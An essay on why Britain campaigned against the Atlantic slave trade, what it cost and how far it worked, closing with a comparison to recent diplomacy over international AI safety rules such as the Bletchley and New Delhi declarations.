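The best-known economic explanation of abolition is in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), by the Trinidadian historian Eric Williams. Williams argued that slavery had helped Britain to industrialise, but that Parliament ended it because it had become unprofitable by the 1830s, when British capitalists wanted free trade. He thought religious outrage mattered much less than earlier historians had believed.

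Kaufmann and Pape say that historians now regard the idea of a declining slave economy as discredited, though History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* calls the economic explanation a general consensus in this century, while criticising it for overlooking cultural change. The figures support Kaufmann and Pape. When the abolition campaign began in 1787, British ships were carrying about 50,000 Africans a year to Caribbean colonies that held half a million people captive, according to the historian Nicholas Radburn, quoted in History Today's *‘Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries’*. The sugar islands' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–07, while Parliament was voting on the ban. Stamatov's *Beyond and against capitalism* (2014) reports that investors in slaving voyages could normally expect a stable return of just under 10 percent.

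Williams had a stronger case about the 1830s, since West Indian sugar output had fallen by then. But the 1807 ban helped cause that fall, so the fall cannot explain why Parliament passed the ban.

Later historians looked for less direct links between capitalism and abolition. David Brion Davis argued in 1975 that industrialists could oppose slavery comfortably because they relied on wage labour, and that condemning slavery helped to justify the oppression of wage workers. Thomas Haskell argued in 1985 that long-distance commerce taught people to think about the remote effects of their actions, and that some of them then applied this habit to slaves in the colonies.

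Stamatov objects to both explanations. French and Catalan industrialists sided with the slaveholders, so industrial capitalism alone did not produce abolitionists. British slave traders managed some of the most complicated long-distance business of their time, and not one of them joined the movement. Many rich Quaker merchants did support it, but only under pressure from reformers in their own church who were less involved in business.

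Economic interest still moved some votes. Ablan (2024) finds that members of Parliament were more likely to support abolition if their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had experienced revolts, and attributes between 37 and 43 votes to this effect. Revolts made slaves a worse investment, so owners became more willing to give them up for compensation. This helps explain why Parliament could free the slaves in British colonies in 1833, but not why it spent money to stop the trade to Cuba and Brazil. Williams's theory doesn't explain that either. A manufacturer who no longer cared about Jamaica would have wanted cheap Cuban sugar and friendly customers in Rio, and the navy's campaign made both harder to get.

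### Five thousand lives and 1.78 percent

Kaufmann and Pape call the campaign the most expensive international moral action in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly from disease, and that it cost Britain an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Suppression: diplomacy, courts and naval patrols | 0.05 |
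| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Giving up the slave trade and sales of goods to slavers | 0.55 |
| Fall in exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Fall in exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Total as printed | 1.78 |

The rows add up to 1.95, not 1.78, and Kaufmann and Pape do not explain the difference in their notes. The 0.17 gap equals the row for exports to West Africa. They may have left that row out of the total because many of those exports were goods for buying captives, which the row above already counts. The individual rows are also hard to check because the table cites only "Kaufmann and Pape 1999", which is missing from their list of references.

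Only the 0.05 percent for suppression, under 3 percent of the printed total, is an estimate of what Britain spent on making other states comply. The compensation was paid for freeing slaves in Britain's own colonies, and most of the rest is income that British merchants and planters might have earned if Britain had gone on trading and using slaves. It is reasonable to count that income when asking whether Britain acted against its own interests.

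Even as a measure of sacrifice, the total may be too high. Merchants who left the slave trade could put their ships and money into other business, so they lost only the difference between the old profit and the new one. It is unclear whether Kaufmann and Pape allowed for this.

In recent years, supporters of a proposed memorial in Portsmouth to the navy's West Africa Squadron have claimed that the squadron alone took 2 percent of Britain's GDP and half the naval budget. Lester, a historian who opposes the memorial, points out that this counts every cost in the table as a cost of the ships. He cites the historian David Eltis, who found that at its peak in the mid-1840s, suppressing the trade occupied about 15 percent of British warships in commission and nearly 10 percent of naval manpower. The navy cut the force sharply in 1840, while assembling a fleet for the Opium War with China, and again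 during the Crimean War.

The memorial's supporters also count 1,587 dead sailors. This is compatible with the estimate of 5,000 deaths because that figure also includes soldiers in the West African garrisons, men on inland expeditions and officials of the mixed commission at Freetown.

Eltis also found that, in absolute terms, Britain spent almost as much on suppression between 1816 and 1862 as it had earned in profits from the slave trade over the same length of time before 1807. But the earlier profits were a larger share of a smaller economy, and Britons had been making money from the trade for about 200 years.

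### Why a minority could make governments pay

Kaufmann and Pape argue that Britain accepted these costs for religious reasons. The core of the antislavery movement was Dissenters, who were Protestants outside the Church of England, and evangelicals inside it. The law barred Dissenters from universities, military commissions and various offices, and made them pay tithes to the Church of England, which owned two slave plantations in Barbados. Colonial governments also persecuted Dissenting missionaries who preached to slaves. Many Dissenters therefore saw slavery as part of the corrupt system that oppressed them at home.

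They also believed that God punished nations. In 1807, when Britain was at war and afraid of revolution, the abolitionist James Stephen told readers to "look to Africa and to the West Indies for the sources of his wrath". To people who believed this, losing money on sugar mattered little. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade, although they said they expected to lose exports to Africa if it was abolished.

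The committed abolitionists, whom opponents mockingly called the Saints, had only about thirty reliable votes in the Commons before 1807. Kaufmann and Pape explain their success by a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups vote for each other's favourite measures. The Saints could not offer this, since they would not bargain over slavery and disagreed about everything else. Instead, a party that helped them gained credit for supporting a popular cause. Conservatives who feared reform in 1807 found abolition an easy concession, because its main effects would be overseas and it left their power at home intact.

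The Reform Act of 1832 widened the vote and gave abolitionists more direct influence. Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate, and between 1835 and 1857 the two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart in the national vote. Neither party could safely offend the Dissenters, so a government would hesitate to abandon the campaign even when it was failing.

The religious part of the theory explains the 1807 Act better than it explains the policing of foreigners. If God punished nations for their own sins, Britain would not be punished for Spain's slave trade. Some abolitionists extended the argument abroad, such as the Unitarian Russell Lant Carpenter, who wrote in 1851 that unless Britain reformed America, America would corrupt Britain. But politics and habit probably explain most of why Britain kept policing foreigners. The Foreign Office had a department for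 the slave trade from 1821, which, according to *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), gave abolitionist societies access to government. Ministers also feared that Britain would lose prestige if it gave up. Palmerston was personally committed as well. McGregor writes that he called suppressing the trade his life's proudest achievement, and finds that he combined duty and humanitarian feeling with a wish to advance British economic and imperial interests.

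### Did the idea spread from abroad?

Kaufmann and Pape think the British case counts against the view, held by many political scientists, that moral campaigns result from universal ideas spreading through networks of activists in different countries. American Quakers did distribute early antislavery books in England and helped start the petitions of 1783, but after that, foreign connections did British abolitionists more harm than good. When the French Revolution turned violent, opponents accused Wilberforce and Clarkson of being revolutionaries, and the movement took more than ten years to recover. British abolitionists later sent money and organisers to France, where many people resented the interference.

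However, this contrast between national religion and universal morality is too sharp. Dissenters condemned slavery because they believed Africans were also God's children and capable of reason. That is a universal claim, even if they wanted to turn freed slaves into obedient English-style Christians. Fear that England would be punished for slavery explains why they would pay so much to end it, but they had to think slavery was wrong before they could fear that punishment.

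Rivalry with other countries could also influence Britain. In *Gunboat Abolitionism*, Blackburn argues that some reformers in the British elite took up abolition as a goal of imperial policy after Britain lost its American colonies. By 1807 Parliament knew that Congress was likely to end slave imports the next year, and Blackburn thinks it wanted to deny the Americans the moral credit. This explanation fits Britain's later concern with prestige, and it could hold even if foreigners persuaded no one in Britain.

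### The vote of March 1850

British politicians knew that the campaign was costly and, by the late 1840s, that it was going badly. In March 1848, according to Hansard, a member told the Commons that "all the blood and treasure" spent on it had been wasted and had increased the trade. William Hutt, a Liberal member who chaired a committee on the question, had asked the House in 1845 how Britons would feel if American or Russian warships chased and burned British smugglers. According to Hansard, he said when proposing a committee that many people doubted Britain had any authority to enforce rules of conduct on other nations.

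On 19 March 1850 Hutt moved that Britain negotiate its way out of every treaty that obliged it to keep a squadron off Africa. He argued that two successive committees had found the policy unwise, according to a news digest from the time reproduced by Dickens Journals Online. William Gladstone, the future prime minister, spoke for withdrawal. The motion lost by 232 votes to 154.

Party pressure as well as principle may have decided the vote. That morning the prime minister, Lord John Russell, summoned about 160 Liberal members to Downing Street and, according to an account quoted in The Spectator, told them he would resign if the motion passed. The magazine complained in the same issue that he had turned the question into a vote of confidence, so the House did not decide it on its merits. The motion would have passed if forty members had changed sides, and Russell evidently thought this was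 possible.

The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied the votes on ending the patrols. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), they found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, was the dominant factor in support for the patrols. Russell's threat makes the 1850 vote weak evidence for this, because even a Liberal who thought the squadron useless had a good reason to save it. Still, Russell risked his government for a policy that brought Britain no direct economic benefit. He may have done so from conviction or because he feared losing the Dissenters, and the vote alone cannot show which.

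His speech that night suggests some conviction. Dickens Journals Online summarises him as saying that if England abandoned its "holy career" it could no longer expect the blessing of heaven. Stephen had used much the same argument in 1807. The month after the speech, Palmerston told the Admiralty that officers could seize slavers in Brazilian waters. The narrow escape in the Commons was probably one reason ministers wanted a quick success.

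Opponents kept trying. Hansard records that after losing another division in July 1858, Hutt told the House that the result did not reflect how members really felt and that he would raise the matter again.

### Slave-grown sugar and British money

Until the 1840s, higher duties on foreign sugar protected the British colonies, where the workers were free after 1838. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that this cost British consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. Their national debt figures imply a national income of about £356 million in 1833, so the 0.05 percent of it spent on suppression would have been roughly £180,000 that year. Higher sugar prices therefore cost the public far more than the navy's patrols did, though some of the protection was a favour to planters.

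In 1841 Lord Melbourne's government tried to remove the extra duty on foreign sugar. Most abolitionists believed in free trade, but they opposed the change because it would raise demand for captives in Cuba and Brazil. Thirty-three members of Melbourne's own party deserted him, and the government fell. The supporters of cheap sugar won in 1846 under Russell, who would speak of Britain's "holy career" in 1850.

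Kaufmann and Pape treat 1846 as the only time an opposing mass movement defeated the abolitionists. This supports their theory about votes and shows the limit of what the British public would pay. Parliament kept the squadron, whose cost few voters noticed, but gave up the protection for free-grown sugar, which everyone paid for at the grocer's. The protection did not return, although Sir Edward Buxton asked the Commons on 31 May 1850, ten weeks after the vote on the squadron, to declare it "unjust and impolitic" to expose free-grown sugar to unrestricted competition from slave-trading countries, as The Spectator reported.

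Parliament punished direct involvement in the slave trade more and more severely, with up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony from 1811 and treatment as piracy from 1824. But it did not forbid British merchants to buy slave-grown coffee from Brazilian planters or to sell them cloth. Hirsch, in *The myth of Britain's 'clean break' with slavery*, argues that Britain went on profiting from slavery through loopholes long after 1833. This profitable trade weakens the claim that Britain sacrificed its interests for the cause, but it does not show that the campaign was a pretext. Canning would not give up Brazil's sugar and cotton in 1822, but four years later he made Brazil promise to end its slave trade.

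## Judging whether the campaign worked

When the Commons voted to keep the squadron in March 1850, British governments had been pressing other states about the slave trade for almost thirty-six years. Members disagreed about whether this had achieved anything, partly because they were measuring different things. A government can condemn a trade without banning it, or ban it without stopping it, and a trade can stop for reasons unrelated to the campaign against it. It therefore helps to ask separately who had condemned the slave trade, who had outlawed it, how many people ships still carried, and how much of any change Britain had caused.

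Britain had most success in getting other states to condemn and outlaw the slave trade. Eight powers condemned it in 1815, and by Martinez's count, more than twenty nations, including all the Atlantic maritime powers, had signed treaties against it by the early 1840s. Denmark, the United States, the Netherlands, France, Spain and Brazil had also passed national bans by 1831. Judged only by treaties and statutes, the campaign looked almost complete in 1842.

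### How many people were shipped

The estimates in SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* look very different. They cover everyone put aboard in Africa, including those who died at sea, and allow for voyages that left no record.

| Thousands of people embarked | 1776–1800 | 1801–25 | 1826–50 | 1851–66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal and Brazil | 673 | 1,161 | 1,300 | 9 |
| Spain | 6 | 168 | 401 | 216 |
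| Britain | 749 | 284 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 433 | 136 | 68 | 0 |
| United States | 67 | 110 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Others | 80 | 19 | 0.4 | 0 |
| All carriers | 2,009 | 1,877 | 1,771 | 226 |
| Average per decade | 803 | 751 | 708 | 141 |

In 1826–50, slave ships carried only 12 percent fewer people than in 1776–1800, when the trade was legal almost everywhere. If 1816–25 was typical of 1801–25, about two and a half million people were put aboard in the thirty-five years after the declaration. Non-British ships carried 41 percent more people in 1826–50 than in 1776–1800, which offset about two-thirds of the decline in the number carried by British ships.

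The rows show the country that historians believe was behind each voyage, which was not always the country whose flag the ship flew. Nearly all the traffic of the 1850s appears under Spain, although most of those ships sailed under the American flag or no flag.

Kaufmann and Pape give a lower average for 1811–50, about 525,000 people a decade. They appear to have used a table that Eltis published in 1987. Martinez cites the same table for arrivals in the Americas, which would exclude deaths at sea, and historians have found many more voyages since then. The newer estimates are not final either, as Manning and Liu (2020), in *Research Note on Captive Atlantic Flows*, filled the gaps in the voyage records with a different statistical method and got totals roughly 10 percent higher than SlaveVoyages. In all three estimates, the trade remained very large until the middle of the century.

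Some of the campaign's legal successes temporarily increased the trade. According to SlaveVoyages, the trade to Brazil peaked in 1828–29, as merchants hurried to land captives before the ban of March 1830.

### How many ships were caught

Martinez compared the annual reports of the mixed commissions with the voyage database. On average, 18.8 percent of known slaving voyages between 1830 and 1845 ended in those courts. The share peaked at 39 percent for ships that set out in 1835, the year Spain accepted the equipment clause.

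These shares are probably too high. Historians built the database partly from court files, so a condemned ship is almost certain to be in it, while captains who landed captives secretly in Cuba tried to leave no trace. The database covers a little over 80 percent of the voyages that historians think took place. If its coverage was the same for 1830–45, and no condemned ship is missing, the real average was about 15 percent. The correction may be smaller, because records for the later years are better.

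But the 18.8 percent leaves out ships the navy took to British vice-admiralty courts, which handled most cases after 1839. Eltis counted cases from both kinds of court and concluded that they condemned about one slave ship in five, which is a reasonable estimate of the risk a slaver ran.

The mixed commissions freed a much smaller share of captives, about one in twenty-five. They released about 78,000 people between 1819 and 1846, while slavers embarked roughly two million. One reason for the difference is that two in five of the condemned ships had no captives aboard. This may also explain why Martinez's article cites the naval historian Christopher Lloyd for an estimate that the navy captured one slaver in four, while *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* cites him for an estimate that it stopped only about 10 percent of the traffic.

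### What a one-in-five risk did to profits

Suppose a merchant spends *C* on a voyage and will take in *R* if the ship gets through. If the chance of capture is *p*, and capture costs him everything, his expected profit is

$$(1 - p)R - C.$$

A voyage broke even on average when *R* was *C*/(1 − *p*). At a one-in-five risk, any voyage that would bring in more than 1.25 times its cost was still worth sending.

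Prices at the time suggest that successful voyages brought in far more than that. If a captive sold for £75, as Sir William Burroughs reckoned in 1818, Sir James Yeo's figure of a fourteenfold markup between Lagos and Brazil puts the purchase price at a little over £5. Martinez gives an average of about 400 captives per ship for 1830–50. A merchant would pay about £2,100 for 400 people, and if a tenth of them died at sea, he would sell the rest for £27,000. Allowing for the risk of capture, he could expect £21,600. He would make money unless the ship, crew, food and bribes cost him more than £19,000. Even at half Burroughs's price, he could spend more than £8,000 on these before losing money.

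This calculation is rough because it combines a valuation made for Spanish claims with prices from the Brazilian route, and both men wanted to make a point. It also ignores that a merchant could sometimes buy his ship back at the court's auction.

A one-in-five risk of losing a ship would have ruined the legal slave trade of the eighteenth century. Its investors normally earned just under 10 percent, so losing every fifth ship would have left them with only £88 for every £100 they spent. For merchants to keep sending ships, the price of captives had to rise in the Americas or fall in Africa. A 25 percent rise in American prices would have restored the old return. The patrols therefore worked much like a tax on captives, and planters who were selling more sugar and coffee every year could afford to pay it.

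Where the risk of capture was much higher, traders did give up. Captain Edward Butterfield captured forty vessels between 1840 and 1842, and Portuguese merchants told him he had taken at least three-fifths of the slavers trying to leave his part of the coast. At that rate, a successful voyage had to bring in two and a half times its cost for traders to break even. Butterfield testified that he once boarded a lawful merchant ship carrying slave traders and their families back to Rio because the business no longer paid. But he commanded three of the fastest ships in the squadron, and the navy could not watch the whole African coast so closely, so traders elsewhere continued to load slaves.

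### Prices, crowding and deaths

Martinez reports, citing Eltis and others, that the price of captives rose considerably during the years of suppression. Insurance also became more expensive and was sometimes unavailable, and some underwriters refused to cover ships seized under the treaties. This shows that the navy made the trade more costly. Higher prices would also mean that planters bought fewer captives than they otherwise would have, but growing demand for sugar and coffee would have raised prices even without patrols. The gap between African and American prices is a better guide to the navy's effect than the American price alone, because planters' demand raises both prices, while the risk of seizure widens the gap between them.

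Critics of the squadron said it made the crossing crueller, because captains packed people more tightly to make up for lost ships. Palmerston denied this to a Commons committee in 1848, but Captain Joseph Denman told the committee it was true. Denman opposed the slave trade and had burned slave dealers' storehouses at Gallinas, so his admission deserves some weight.

The voyage records from before 1850 give the critics only limited support. Manning and Liu grouped the known voyages into forty routes and found that, on most routes, the average numbers of people embarked and landed hardly changed from the 1650s to the 1840s. Captains may still have used smaller and faster ships, in which the same number of people would have had less room.

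On the late routes to the Caribbean, which by then meant mostly Cuba, ships did carry more people. The average from West Central Africa rose from 352 people per ship before 1850 to 686 afterwards, and the share who survived fell from 89 to 81 percent. The average from the Bight of Benin rose from 359 to 564. Manning and Liu say that survival fell on both routes, but their estimates for the Bight of Benin show it rising from 82 to 86 percent. The late figures rest on only 24 documented voyages from West Central Africa and 5 from the Bight of Benin, and the later ships may have been larger.

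Their estimates also show how dangerous a rescue could be. Most slave voyages that ended in Africa did so because the navy had captured the ships and sent them to Sierra Leone or St Helena. About 20 percent of the people on such ships from the Bight of Biafra died, compared with 18 percent of those carried from there to the Caribbean. For ships from West Central Africa, the rate was about 11 percent on both journeys. Some captives were already dying when the navy found them, but many more spent weeks in the same hold on the way to court.

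### The inquiries of 1848–50

Committees of both Houses of Parliament heard dozens of witnesses on whether to continue the campaign. William Smith, who had been a judge at the Sierra Leone mixed court for several years between 1825 and 1834, called it "a failure". He did not expect any system to succeed, "because the demand for slaves will always create a supply". Commodore Charles Hotham, who commanded the squadron from 1846 to 1849, knew of no way to end the trade and suggested a new treaty allowing Brazil to continue it for a fixed period.

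Hotham was not a strong witness. He admitted that he had known nothing about Africa when he took command, and said that he had not consulted any of his officers. Smith had much more experience, but he had left the court before the equipment clause came into use.

Palmerston replied that without the patrols the trade would have "increased in a vast proportion", and that planters would have used cheap slaves to cultivate huge tracts of Brazil. He estimated that over ten years the ships captured empty would have carried about 190,000 people. Martinez makes a similar calculation for the 225 empty ships that the mixed commissions condemned. At 400 people each, they would have carried 90,000.

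Neither number measures how many people were saved from slavery, because the dealers still held the captives and another ship could come for them. The last slaver that Butterfield captured carried people whom dealers had kept in barracoons, the holding pens on the coast, for fourteen months because his blockade had stopped ships from getting away. They were freed only because he caught the ship that finally loaded them. Martinez acknowledges that nobody can say, without much more elaborate statistics, how many of the 90,000 went to the Americas on other ships.

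Palmerston's broader claim was more plausible, although he could not prove it. Demand in Brazil was rising, and captives would have been cheaper without the patrols. That demand also helps explain why the trade was still so large after decades of effort, so its size in 1848 did not by itself show that the patrols had done nothing.

Abolitionists who argued against the patrols also used weak numbers. In 1838 Buxton argued that Africa was losing about 400,000 people a year to the Atlantic trade, counting deaths as well as captives shipped, and that this was twice the loss of half a century earlier. SlaveVoyages estimates that about 71,000 captives a year were embarked in 1826–50, compared with 80,000 in 1776–1800. If Buxton's total was right, more than four people must have died in Africa for each one put aboard. If the loss had also doubled, the wars and marches that supplied the ships must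 have become far deadlier.

Smith soon turned out to be partly wrong. Brazil's planters still wanted captives in 1851, but the supply stopped because Brazilian officials no longer let anyone land them. He was right that cruisers on the African coast could not end the trade while importers could count on buyers and a safe place to land captives.

### The claim that Britain ended 80 percent of the trade

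Kaufmann and Pape write that direct British efforts eliminated about 80 percent of the slave trade, and that independent French and American decisions eliminated the rest. Their one supporting footnote cites Eltis and also Bethell's history of the Brazilian trade, but they show no calculation. The figure seems to come from dividing the trade by who was buying or carrying. In the SlaveVoyages estimates for 1776–1825, French and American carriers account for 19 percent of the people embarked, which leaves about 80 percent for everyone else. Embarkations by carrier are a different measure from imports, and the match may be a coincidence, but a division of this kind would explain the number.

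Dividing the trade in this way gives Britain full credit for ending its own trade and the trade to Brazil and Cuba, which assumes that those two markets would never have closed without British pressure. But the Brazilian cabinet enforced its law of 1850 on land, and Cuban officials and Lincoln's government played a large part in ending the Cuban trade. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* criticises the historian Niall Ferguson for writing that Palmerston simply sent a gunboat and Brazil gave way, since Brazil had already banned the trade in 1831 to no effect. The French and American decisions were not wholly independent either, because France gave up its five-year term when it needed British support in 1815. Britain's share could be higher or lower than 80 percent, and the evidence does not support such a precise figure.

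A more useful measure is how many years earlier the trade ended because of Britain. British officials estimated that more than 50,000 captives a year were reaching Brazil in the late 1840s. If British warships brought the end forward by ten years, they prevented about half a million people from being shipped there, more than six times as many as the mixed commissions freed. If Brazil would have acted within a year or two anyway, the number is 50,000 to 100,000. Brazil kept slavery until 1888, so without outside pressure its planters might have gone on buying captives for decades.

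The ten years are only an illustration, but the comparison suggests that the campaign's largest effect, if it had one, came from pushing governments to close their own ports. Captures at sea raised the price of captives and freed tens of thousands of people, but they did not by themselves bring the trade near its end.

### What became of the declaration

The Vienna declaration is hard to credit with much of this. Oxford University Press describes the treaties of 1817 as a fairly direct result of the Vienna settlement, but Britain had paid Spain and Portugal for them. Signing also made little visible difference to conduct. France, Spain and Portugal all signed, and their subjects went on trading slaves for decades. Brazil, which did not exist as a state in 1815, promised in 1826 to treat slave trading as piracy, a stronger commitment than anything in the declaration.

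The declaration's influence on international law was greater. Oxford University Press credits it with making abolition a principle of general international law. *Le droit international antiesclavagiste des « nations civilisées » 1815-1945 (new book)*, the Max Planck Institute Luxembourg's notice of Michel Erpelding's study, calls it the first multilateral instrument to condemn the trade. Dozens of treaties followed. Martinez goes further and calls the campaign the first successful international human rights campaign, although she mainly credits the treaties and the courts.

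Erpelding described the campaign's limits in a talk printed in the American Society of International Law's *Reparations Under International Law for Enslavement of African Persons in the Americas* (2022). The declaration separated the slave trade from slavery, so states could oppose the trade while protecting slavery. In the Treaty of Ghent of 1814, for example, the United States agreed to join Britain against the trade, while Britain agreed to return slaves to American owners (it later paid compensation instead). Even in the 1850s, Erpelding says, international arbitrators held that states had to return fugitive slaves to foreign owners unless the fugitives were victims of illegal trading. The powers began to act against slavery itself only after several of them had abolished it at home, and at the Berlin conference of 1885 they agreed to end it in Africa. Some powers then subjected Africans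 in their colonies to forced labour, and lawyers argued for decades about whether this broke the antislavery principle.

The treaties widened the idea of enslavement, because the mixed commissions that decided whether a ship was slaving looked at how the people aboard were treated rather than at their legal status. Erpelding sees this as an early step towards the view that a person can be enslaved in fact without being a slave in law.

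He also has a more basic objection to treating 1815 as the origin of the ban. He and other speakers at the symposium argued that transatlantic slavery was never lawful under a universal law that included African states. If so, European governments were giving up an exception they had made for themselves, not creating a prohibition. The declaration would then matter mainly as evidence of when they began to admit having made that exception.

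The distinction between the slave trade and slavery still affects the law. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes enslavement a crime against humanity. According to a lecture in The Round Table, a journal of Commonwealth affairs, Sierra Leone has proposed that a planned treaty on crimes against humanity should name the slave trade as well. Other states and a large coalition of civil society groups support the proposal. At the time of the lecture, the United Kingdom had not said that it would support it.

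## Winning agreement on AI safety rules from states outside the group that wrote them

Governments have negotiated over the slave trade for more than two centuries, but have held summits on AI safety only since 2023. An AI safety norm is a standard for what developers and governments should do to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. For example, developers should test a powerful model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, before releasing it. They should not train a model they cannot keep under control. Some proposals would enforce this by limiting compute, the specialised chips and data centres that training requires. Developers should also report serious incidents quickly so that others can protect themselves.

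A company could escape any of these rules by moving its work to a country without them, much as slave traders changed flags. States that adopt the rules therefore want states outside the agreement to follow them too.

People promoting such rules tend to cite precedents other than the slave trade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and cites the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens a new channel between Washington and Beijing to the nuclear hotline. The comparison with the slave trade comes from outside the group promoting the rules, and it fits some of the tasks much better than others.

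### Who has signed what

| Text | Who accepted it | Some who did not | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia, Pakistan, South Africa | A warning about catastrophic harm and a promise to cooperate |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 states, including China and India | United States, Britain | Principles for inclusive and sustainable AI |
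| UN resolution, August 2025 | The General Assembly, without a vote | None at the time | A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue, on non-military AI only |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 states, the EU and a UN agency on the first list | Pakistan, Nigeria, South Africa | Voluntary platforms and guidelines |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The two governments | Everyone else | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents |
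| White House accord, September 2026 | Six AI firms | Every foreign government | Voluntary controls, audits and board oversight |

At Bletchley Park, Britain got China and the United States to agree that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They have not since signed anything together that describes the danger as plainly. Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain thought the text lacked practical clarity and avoided the harder questions about national security, while J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

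Both states came back for New Delhi, where the declaration left them little to object to. The text that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The closest it comes to a safety rule is a sentence recognising "the importance of security in AI systems", alongside voluntary measures led by industry. Fortune (2026) judged the week stronger on investment than on binding commitments. Fortune counted 88 endorsers and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* lists 91, so a few of the missing states may have joined since.

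Most of the 87 states probably joined when the text was nearly finished, rather than helping to write it. A revised draft in the files of the Council of the EU has the same conclusion as the final version, with the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsing countries' names. Most states had not been asked to join earlier initiatives. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of a UN advisory body, compared seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. The seven were the United States, Canada, Japan and the four largest economies in Western Europe.

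The UN panel and dialogue were meant to correct this, since every member state can take part in the dialogue. But the panel may only summarise evidence, not prescribe policy, and the United States has since turned against the process. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

Washington and Beijing have dealt with each other directly instead. During Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. The two published versions match closely, except that the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council called it AI.

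The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower rule against AI launching major strikes on its own, and adds that neither side has explained how it would work. The first rule would cover far more decisions than the second, and the public has only officials' descriptions to go on. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*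 (2026), describes no agreed safety mechanism.

In 1815 Britain, the strongest naval power, asked for the new norm. In 2026 the United States, which has the strongest AI industry, rejects global rules while China, its main rival, calls for them, so it is not obvious which state is the reluctant one.

### Principles without dates

The Vienna declaration set no date for abolition either, but it called abolition an obligation, which British diplomats could hold the signers to. Diplomats could do much less with the New Delhi declaration, whose signers "take note" of a charter, a commons and a network, and remain committed to "advancing our shared aspirations". They also promise to respect national sovereignty, as the Vienna signers did when they left each ruler to choose his own date, but only the Vienna signers accepted a duty.

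Bletchley came closer to the Vienna pattern. Its declaration set no deadlines, but for about fifteen months it did prepare the way for further commitments. The governments there backed an international scientific report on AI risks. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The plans were due by the Paris summit, and about a dozen companies have published one. That is a small result, and some of those companies would have published a plan anyway, but it is the clearest case in the summit series of a promise with a deadline that outsiders could check.

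After Seoul, the texts became less substantive while the number of signatures tripled. The best evidence that states now sign instead of accepting duties is the American signature at New Delhi. The administration had refused to accept the Paris statement, and nine months after New Delhi it was still rejecting global rules in Shenzhen, so it evidently did not expect to give anything up by signing. The Spanish and Portuguese ministers at Vienna, by contrast, had bargained hard before they signed.

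The two cases also differ in follow-up. Britain spent fifty years pressing the same governments to end the slave trade. The AI summits change hosts each time, and each host has brought its own theme, from safety in Britain to development in India. No government has gone back to the signers to ask for a date by which they will comply. If that is right, the weakness of the recent texts matters less than it seems, because even a strong declaration would have achieved little without a sponsor to follow it up.

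The US–China channel is more modest than any of the declarations, but it is more specific. It can be tested by checking whether officials in both capitals can reach each other about an AI incident. The two governments also set their next exchange for November 2026.

### Paying for consent

Britain paid Spain and Portugal in cash. The equivalent offers in AI would be chips, access to the best models, or a share of the profits and scientific gains. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and keep non-members from undercutting the rules. This resembles the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised states without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear energy if they did not build bombs.

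Governments have used chips as an inducement, but for purposes other than AI safety. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have let buyers in most countries import large quantities of advanced chips if their data centres met American security standards. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its stronger chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, with no promise about safety. In November 2026 the United States, India and eight other nations signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the partners treat this as a shared endeavour amid competition with China. Membership may well bring better access to chips, but it depends on taking a side in the rivalry rather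 than on how carefully a country's companies train their models.

Offering chips in return for agreement to safety rules could fail as Britain's payments to Spain and Portugal did, because the sponsor cannot easily take back what it has given. A government that has installed the chips can keep using them if it later breaks its promise, although the seller could reduce this risk by spreading deliveries over several years. Online access to a model is much easier to withdraw, because the company can switch it off the same day. Access can also be made to depend on continued compliance, a condition that neither Spain nor Portugal ever faced.

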